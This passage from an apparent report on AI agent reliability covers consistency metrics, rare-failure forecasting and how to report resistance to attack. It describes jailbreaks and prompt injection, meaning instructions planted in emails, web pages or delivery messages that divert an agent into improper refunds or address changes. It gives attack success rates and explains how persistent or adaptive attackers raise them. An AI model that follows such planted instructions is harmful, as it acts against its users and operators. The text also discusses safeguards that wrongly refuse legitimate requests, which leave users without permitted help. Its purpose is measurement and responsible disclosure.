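The broadest study of these questions comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They ran every task five times under identical conditions, then again with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately introduced tool faults. Twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

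| Aspect | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps after tool faults, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
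| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are |

A task with success rate p gets an outcome consistency score of (2p − 1)². A task the agent completes in all five runs scores 1, one it completes in four scores 0.36, and one it completes in three scores 0.04. A task it fails all five times also scores 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent. A buyer who looked at this metric without accuracy could therefore choose an agent that reliably fails.

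Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, their overall reliability score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time, even though the team had turned off random word choice where the models allowed it. Tool faults had little effect on most models, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. The agents' stated confidence has come to match their success rates better, though on GAIA it still doesn't separate successes from failures well. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

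These results don't settle how reliable today's agents are. The study predates the GPT-6 models, used one harness per benchmark, and included only 26 customer-service tasks, which is a small sample even with repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of metrics is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a company that wants varied ideas from a brainstorming tool doesn't need it to be consistent.

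I don't expect accuracy figures to replace the other measures soon, because two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can fail very differently, as the table of three agents shows. A more basic objection to the other measures is that reliability will improve as models do, since an agent that is right 100% of the time is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

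Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on an earlier version of the study with 14 models, asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends that reports give the variation between runs for each task, the effect of rewording and faults, and the worst outcomes as well as the average. It asks NIST to warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability, and to have claims state whether a person will check the agent's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone.

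Running the full test set five times costs five times as much as running it once, which is an obstacle for long agent tasks. A developer could instead run the full set once and repeat a random fifth of it. This would show how much results vary between runs, for less than twice the cost of a single full run.

### When the test finds no failures

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

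(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be near 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. The retailer could see 30 failures a week. Testers would need 300,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 100,000.

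Some software hides this problem. When every run succeeds, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, so a report may print "0% ± 0%". *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) handles the case better by giving an interval of 0% to 16% for the miss rate of GPT-6 Luna, which missed none of 20 flaws in one test. The same row of results shows that the model also flagged 18 of 20 valid cases as flawed, so it caught every flaw by rejecting nearly everything.

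The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 tests were 100 conversations run ten times each, the agent has faced only 100 different conversations, so as many as 3% of the retailer's conversations could be of a kind the agent always gets wrong.

Differences between very good models can matter too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with accuracy above 99.9% still differed by up to 2.4 times in failure rate. The rates it quotes range from 254 to 614 failures per million. Because failures cluster in certain kinds of input, the paper's method concentrates testing on those inputs, which takes far fewer runs than sampling evenly.

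### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear even in deployment simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

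*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce an unsafe one on another run. It calls the chance of an unsafe answer on any one run the prompt's elicitation probability. The paper's method has three steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability for each of several hundred test prompts.
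2. Take the ten highest and work out how quickly the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.
3. Extend that trend to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer would have good reason to expect failures at that scale, even if it saw none in testing.

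Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities. A developer can still use forecasts with errors of up to a factor of ten to judge whether to expect a dangerous failure once a year or every day, though they would be useless for planning a support desk.

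The extrapolation assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may stop being true if the retailer starts selling gift cards or attackers adapt to the model. Because the trend is estimated from ten prompts, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast, and a small set may contain nothing from the most dangerous part of the range. Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to work beyond that, but nobody has checked it against billions of real requests.

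Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, since estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many more runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of runs needed by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results to match the original. This can estimate a chance of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the failure rate on one prompt is a poor estimate of the rate across a whole topic.

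Any measured rate of rare failures also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using artificial prompts drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The estimates varied substantially when the distribution changed. The paper recommends using these estimates to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

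### Failures that happen together

Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how many of an agent's mistakes a user can catch by asking a second model. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but shared mistakes raise that rate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

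*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. When a system has a backup model, multiplying the two models' separate failure rates can therefore make the system look many times safer than it is. A report that claims a low failure rate for such a system should give the rate measured for the two models together.

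Failures can also cluster. If the retailer changes its return period and the agent keeps quoting the old one, every customer who asks about it that week may get the wrong answer. The yearly failure rate might barely change, but the support desk would be overwhelmed. Test results can cluster too. Fifty conversations written from the same template provide less evidence than fifty unrelated ones, so a confidence interval that assumes they are independent will be too narrow.

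### Mistakes by the grader

A confidence interval doesn't account for the grader's mistakes unless the testers include them. In the retailer's example, the staff's regrading lowered the estimate from 92% to about 89%, but that correction comes from only 100 conversations and has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Combining this error with the sampling error gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%, more than twice as wide as the reported 89% to 94%. Regrading more conversations would improve the estimate more than running new ones.

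Wrong answer keys can distort reliability measures as well as accuracy, because an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the clean tasks, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better.

When a grader gives marks instead of a pass or fail, the failure rate also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by success in all three runs, with a pass mark of 0.75. Varying the pass mark between 0.70 and 0.80 changed the ranking little, but raising it to 0.90 changed the ranking considerably more. Evaluators should report the pass mark and whether a nearby one would change the conclusion.

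### How bad the failures are

A failure rate counts a clumsy reply and a refund to the wrong person equally. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity and multiply the average weight by how often violations occur. They leave the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well. In their customer-service tests, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

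For the retailer, a plain count by severity would be easier to use than a weighted score. The 40 failures in its 500 conversations might break down as follows, again with invented figures:

| Failure | Count | Rate | 95% interval | Expected per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has to repeat information or write again | 27 | 5.4% | 3.7% to 7.7% | 370 to 770 |
| Customer does not get a refund that is due | 12 | 2.4% | 1.4% to 4.1% | 140 to 410 |
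| Agent sends a refund to the wrong person | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 1.1% | 4 to 110 |

Misdirected refunds are the most expensive failure, and their rate is the least certain. Because the test found only one case in 500, the retailer can't tell whether to expect four a week or more than a hundred. It could test several thousand more conversations that involve refunds, or keep requiring human approval for payments until it has enough records of its own.

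## Reporting resistance to deliberate attack

The retailer's failure rates describe how often the agent fails with honest customers. Someone who wants a refund they aren't owed will look for failures and repeat whatever works. Some attackers use jailbreaks to get past a model's refusals. Others use prompt injection, putting an instruction in material the model processes, such as a message or a web page, to divert it from the task its user or operator set.

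Testers usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, or a defence rate, the share that fail. Both depend on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a clear example. Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade, its automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

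| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, injection probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 fell from second place to last when the attacker changed. The order changed again when probes inspected tool results before the model acted on them, putting Fable 5.1 first.

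Anthropic treats the newer attacker as a stress test. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it later attacked, and a real attacker would seldom know the target so well or get 200 tries before someone noticed. The 90.93% figure therefore doesn't predict what users of Opus 5 will experience. The 2.68% figure doesn't either, because the older attacker had also trained on those scenarios.

### What has to accompany the rate

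A report should say whether the attacks were fixed in advance or adapted to the model's replies, and how many attempts or how much effort the attacker was allowed. It should say whether the developer trained the model against the same attacker, and whether the test covered the model alone or with its safeguards. Readers also need the criterion for harm and the number of legitimate requests that the protected system refused.

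OpenAI gives much of this for GPT-6 Astra, whose card has four main robustness tests.

| Test | Attacks | Relation to training | What the attacker faced | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Fixed prompts | Half from a held-out attacker | Model alone | Share refused |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Adaptive | Held-out attackers | Model alone | Share resisted at each attacker budget |
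| Indirect prompt injection, internal | Automated, from GPT-Red | Model trained against GPT-Red | Not specified | 99.79% average defence per query |
| Indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan | 1,810 curated attacks | Not specified | Safeguards on | 8.5% success within 15 attempts |

A developer can easily compare models by running a fixed set of prompts on each new one. But a model may do well only because its training included similar attacks. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each fixed set from a held-out attacker, one it had not used to generate training data. Reports should give the results for the two halves separately. An overall refusal rate of 97% could be the average of 99% on familiar attacks and 95% on unfamiliar ones, and the lower figure better indicates how the model would handle new kinds of attack.

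An adaptive attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. In OpenAI's multi-turn test, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This is pass^k from the previous section, applied to defence. Astra did better than earlier models. The attackers differed considerably from those in its training, so OpenAI considers the result promising evidence that the training generalises.

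The internal evidence on prompt injection is weaker on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built after its latest models had saturated common robustness tests. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models. The average defence rate against indirect injections, which come from third-party content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The rate against direct injections, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, reached 99.99%. The card doesn't mention testing with an attacker held out of training for either figure, so part of Astra's score may come from training against GPT-Red.

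The criterion for harm can change a result even when everyone agrees on what happened. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had answered only requests permitted by the company's policy in all 11. In four sessions the testers obtained a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model. The count is 11 if the criterion is a tester's report, four if it is a working exploit, and zero if Fable 5.1 must have produced the exploit alone.

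A model that refused everything would have a perfect defence rate, so a report should also show how often the model fails to help legitimate users. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate or dual-use ones. Opus 5 refused only 83.6% of the malicious requests but helped with 99.7% of the rest. A security team that does legitimate work might prefer Opus 5.

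These tests ran without the classifiers that protect the released product. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block more harmless requests than Opus 5's because the company chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. A report that gives attack results with safeguards on should also count wrongly refused requests with the same safeguards on. Attacks are rare in most businesses, so safeguards can block more honest customers than attackers. If five of the retailer's 10,000 weekly conversations were attacks and the safeguards wrongly blocked 0.5% of the rest, they would stop at most five attackers and about 50 honest customers.

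### From one attempt to a thousand

OpenAI's 99.79% means that 0.21% of queries ended in a successful attack. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.9979ⁿ

This gives an attacker about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and 88% in 1,000. At the earlier defence rate of 96.23%, the chance in 100 attempts would be 98%. The improvement is substantial, but by this calculation a persistent attacker still has a good chance of succeeding.

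Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the attacker's chance of success when successes are concentrated in a few weak targets. Suppose that attacks on 2.1% of targets succeed one time in ten, and attacks on the rest never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.21%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target has only about a 2% chance of success, because most targets can't be broken by any number of attempts.

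Published results show this clustering. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts. VentureBeat reported 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards. The last two rows below come from the Fable 5.1 card and show results that were also measured without injection probes.

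| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, older attacker | 2.68% | 200 | over 99% | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 200 | 99% | 6 of 14 scenarios |

The average rate understates the risk when an attacker learns. Suppose someone fails 50 times at Astra's average rate, then finds a method that works once in 20 tries and makes 50 more attempts. The chance of at least one success in the 100 attempts is about 93%, compared with 19% if every attempt had succeeded at the average rate. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 shows how much difference a better method can make. An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. As Anthropic points out, one malicious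 email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every vulnerable agent that reads it.

A per-attempt average helps predict the total number of successful attacks. A thousand attempts like those in OpenAI's test would produce about two successes on average, regardless of how they cluster. Testers have to measure success at several budgets, as OpenAI did for jailbreaks, to show what a persistent attacker can do. They should also report the share of scenarios with at least one success. In Anthropic's computer-use test, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios, which suggests a single weakness to fix.

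### How Anthropic and outside testers report the risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says simply that the new model is more resistant. Neither statement identifies an attacker, although the choice of attacker greatly changed Opus 5's coding results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol without specifying an attacker or a budget.

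Summaries can also be more favorable than the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes researchers' complaint that the card played down weaker resistance to prompt injection by reporting it under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Buyers should therefore rely on the figures in a card's tables, along with the test conditions, rather than on the announcement's description of them.

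The full Fable 5.1 card is much more informative than either announcement. It separates coding, computer use and browser use, and gives results with and without added protections. It also shows that an older model often answered in Fable's place, because the product can pass on a request that a cybersecurity or biology classifier blocks. In the coding test with the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

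That zero is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have handled the other requests, because the classifier filtered them out before they reached the model. Customers use the model and classifier together, so they need the combined rate.

In the browser test, the success rate of attacks depended on the safeguards. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks first developed against the older Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. None succeeded with the strongest safeguards on, and Anthropic says its browser product always runs with some protection. By the rule of three, zero successes in 110 environments could still mean a weakness in nearly 3% of similar environments. The test also doesn't show how often attacks adapted to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards would succeed.

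Outside testers have their own methods and interests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks for consequences such as stolen data. That is closer to the retailer's situation than a set of coding problems. But PromptArmor is a security company, so it benefits from high attack success rates, just as developers benefit from low ones. It promotes the benchmark for its leading success rates on models from every provider, and calls it the only known benchmark to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. The results are good evidence that certain attacks are possible, but they don't show how often an ordinary business will suffer one.

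Outside tests can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used thinking, and the Fable 5.1 card corrects the settings.

### Whether the figures can be compared

Astra's 99.79% and Fable 5.1's 56.87% can't be compared, even after converting the first to an attack success rate of 0.21%, because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting all differ. The closest match is Gray Swan's collection of attacks from public competitions, on which both developers report results.

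| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| Number of attacks | 1,810 | 1,804 |
| Protection | Safeguards on | Standard classifiers, older model as fallback, no injection-specific protection |
| Earlier model on the same benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | Claude Fable 5, 6.5% |

The tester and the number of attempts are the same, and the attacks appear to be nearly the same. Fable 5.1 was probably harder to divert with this collection, since six extra attacks can't explain a gap of more than eight times. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the models themselves, because the safeguards differ. Anthropic also warns that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on the resulting attacks, and excludes such models from its own comparison. A buyer would need to know whether participants in the competitions had targeted either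 of OpenAI's models.

Even a fair comparison on these attacks might not hold against a new attacker. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, but on a different set of coding scenarios, the newer version of Shade succeeded in more than half of its individual attempts. Evaluators would have to test Astra against that version of Shade on the same scenarios to determine which model better resists a determined attacker.

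Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models in November, and OpenAI has released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for the older models don't apply to these new ones.

### Reporting the result without the attack

A report can give all of this without printing any prompts. Anthropic's account of Trajectory Labs' work lists hours, requests and outcomes, and OpenAI can plot resistance against the number of attempts without showing their text. An entry for the retailer's support agent could look like this, again with invented figures.

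| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Get a refund that company policy forbids |
| Criterion for harm | The payment record shows an improper refund; a confused or rude reply does not count |
| Attacker | Automated and adaptive; an outside firm ran it without access to the agent's instructions |
| Relation to training | The developer never trained the model on this attacker's output |
| Attacker budget | 100 attempts in each of 40 scenarios |
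| Model alone | 120 of 4,000 attempts succeeded, in 14 scenarios |
| With safeguards | 12 of 4,000 attempts succeeded; attackers broke 0 scenarios on the first attempt, 1 within 10 attempts and 3 within 100 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 1 in 1,000 for the model alone, 4 in 1,000 with safeguards |
| Severity | One refund at a time, up to the value of the order; no attack worked in more than one scenario |
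| Withheld | Prompts, transcripts and descriptions of the methods |

The severity entry follows part of Anthropic's scheme for rating jailbreaks. The scheme covers how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A developer can publish a rating on each point without describing the jailbreak itself.

An attacker who reads the entry learns that repeated attempts sometimes succeed, which most attackers already assume. A finer breakdown could reveal more, since a high attack success rate for one narrow kind of message would show attackers what to try first. The developer can combine small categories, or publish the breakdown after fixing the weakness.

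The retailer learns that the safeguards cut the number of vulnerable scenarios from 14 to 3 out of 40, but wrongly refuse about 30 more conversations a week. Because three is a small count, the 95% interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios is wide, from about 3% to 20%, so the retailer should keep human approval for large refunds. Attackers broke one scenario within 10 attempts and three within 100, so limiting attempts by blocking an account after several rejected refund claims would probably help, at least until the attacker opens another account.

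## Deciding which details to withhold

The refund-attack entry leaves out the prompts, the transcripts and the methods. Few readers would object, but developers also leave things out for worse reasons, and readers can't tell the difference from the omission alone. A report should therefore give a reason for each omission.

### Reasons for withholding

ISED favors publishing details by default, with three kinds of exception. Details of a successful attack can help someone repeat it. Some test content is hazardous in itself, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Harmless test items can leak into training data once they are public.

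These reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. An attack may become useless once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. Correct instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous never become safe to publish, whatever happens to the model. A leaked question about refunds hurts only the people who rely on the score, and testers can publish it when they retire the test. If testers write only "withheld for security", readers can't tell whether they will ever see the material.

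Developers may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that it doesn't require companies to reveal proprietary methods. That is reasonable, but a developer that withholds its instructions to the model for commercial reasons should say so and not call it a safety measure.

Embarrassment does not justify withholding a detail. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. One way to detect this in AI reporting is to ask whether the developer would have withheld the detail if the result had been good. For example, a company that publishes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one model but calls the next model's 20% too sensitive to publish is protecting its sales.

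### What openness and secrecy achieve

Publishing the details of a test allows other people to repeat it, and Reuel and colleagues found that very few results have a second measurement to check them against. It also makes selective reporting easier to catch. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. A reader can spot either practice only if the report gives the number of variants tested and the source of the comparison scores.

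Defenders at other organizations may also need the details. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to divert 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. A developer that finds such an attack and tells nobody may leave its competitors' customers exposed to it.

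Secrecy is most valuable for information that an attacker can use without further work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. With a finished attack prompt, that group includes almost anyone who can copy text, whereas an attacker who knows only the success rate still has to do nearly all the work of developing the attack.

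Information about defences can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. When the detector filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Publishing the exact score at which a classifier blocks a message would similarly help attackers write messages that score just below it.

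A developer planning to release a model's weights has more reason than other developers both to publish its results and conclusions early and to be careful about publishing working attacks. It can't recall the copies people have downloaded or force anyone to update them, so a published attack may keep working on old copies for years. McCaslin and colleagues point out that because such releases are irreversible, public evidence is especially important beforehand.

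### Evidence from software security

People who find security flaws in software have argued for decades about whether to withhold the details at first. Full disclosure means telling everyone at once. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and the public later, which gives the vendor time to write a patch but may also let it ignore the problem.

Disclosing a flaw seems to make vendors patch it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure raised the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times. To illustrate with invented figures, if undisclosed flaws each had a 1% chance of being patched on any given day, half would be patched within about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would be patched within about 27 days.

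The raw data look less favourable to disclosure. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted patch times from data the same team had released and contrasted the result with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But a simple plot can mislead, because Arora and colleagues found that vendors respond faster to severe flaws. If finders report severe flaws privately more often, private reporting will appear to get flaws patched faster than it does.

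Attackers also react to publicity. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws after full disclosure with those after limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, especially when many flaws were being reported at once, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same.

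In an article for the LSE's business blog, the two researchers say they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, which they take as a sign that firms had adopted countermeasures earlier. They therefore decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. However, the alerts count attempted attacks and are a poor measure of losses. Equal numbers of attacks don't imply equal harm, since an attack is more likely to succeed if it arrives before a firm has installed the patch.

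Together, these studies support giving the vendor a head start and limiting how long it lasts. The right limit is harder to find, because the vendor needs time to write a good patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper, treats the speed and quality of the patch as depending on how long the vendor is protected from publicity.

### Where the comparison with AI models holds and breaks

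Much of this also applies to AI models. Outsiders find weaknesses that developers miss, and a developer may put off an expensive fix if nobody else knows about the problem. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also update it for every user at once, as a website's owner can.

The main difference is that prompt injection has no fix like the typical software patch, which Shevlane and Dafoe describe as quick to write, easy to distribute and completely effective. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can stop the older attack completely by sending the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats them as a command. A language model has no equivalent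 boundary between its instructions and a stranger's email. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Blocking known wordings doesn't help much, because an attacker can always rephrase.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier reached a similar view of machine learning in general. It expected fixes to be partial and to cost money or reduce performance. It wanted disclosures to inform users as well as vendors, since users would have to take more of the precautions themselves. It also recommended including more working exploits in disclosures, partly because exploits then were brittle and seldom worked outside the laboratory. That recommendation is now out of date, because an attack that works against several families of current models is much more dangerous to publish.

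Some misuse of AI exploits people's habits, which developers can't change with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising colleagues by voice is useful, and a company can't easily persuade its staff to stop doing so.

The AI industry also lacks many of the reporting channels and policies that coordinated disclosure depends on. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% gave no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks. Among those, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

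Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that recipients don't share reports with other organisations by default. Someone who discovers an attack that works on many models therefore has to notify each developer separately, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres where organisations can subscribe to reports about a particular model, as Meta might for Llama 3.3.

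The UK's AI Security Institute and the NCSC have welcomed programmes that pay outsiders to report ways around safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they left open how public such programmes should be and how to handle attacks that transfer between models. So the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities are a sound starting point for deciding when to publish, but they can't determine whether a working AI attack should ever become public.

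### Five questions for each detail

Most tests contain some details that can be published and some that should be withheld, so a developer should decide on each detail separately rather than classify the whole test as public or secret. It can ask five questions about each detail.

1. **Who needs it?** A buyer needs the failure rate to make a decision. An engineer needs the exact prompt to reproduce the failure.
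2. **What could an attacker infer from it?** The answer depends on what else the report contains. If the report hides the name of the affected tool but says that the attack caused a payment, an attacker can guess the tool.
3. **Is it already public?** If it is, secrecy achieves little. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against a tempting extension of this argument, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher could say that, so they recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.
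4. **Does a fix exist?** A fix counts only when the people at risk have it. For an open-weight model, many never will.
5. **What conclusion becomes uncheckable without it?** If a developer claims that its new safeguard stops most attacks but withholds the number of attempts, nobody can assess the claim.

The fifth question keeps developers from using the others as a general excuse to withhold details. If a detail would help attackers but also supports an important conclusion, the developer should look for a less precise version that still lets readers check the conclusion. If there isn't one, the developer can show the detail to an independent party and publish an attestation, or drop the claim.

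### A prompt-injection test, detail by detail

Suppose an outside firm tests the retailer's support agent by planting instructions in messages from delivery companies, which the agent reads when it traces a parcel. The firm tries to make the agent change the delivery address on another customer's order, with 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The developer is working on a fix, and the wording of the successful attempts is not public.

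| Detail | Who needs it | What an attacker gains | What becomes uncheckable without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate: 30 of 2,000 attempts, in 5 of 40 scenarios | Every buyer | Almost nothing | Whether the risk is acceptable | Publish now |
| Attacker budget: 50 adaptive attempts per scenario | Every buyer | A rough idea of the effort required | Whether the rate covers a persistent attacker | Publish now |
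| Attack category: instructions in messages from third parties | Buyers and other developers | Little, since the category is well known | Whether the test covers the buyer's own risks | Publish now, without a finer breakdown |
| Affected tool: address changes | Companies that have switched the tool on | A target | Whether a buyer's own system is exposed | Tell affected customers now; publish after the fix |
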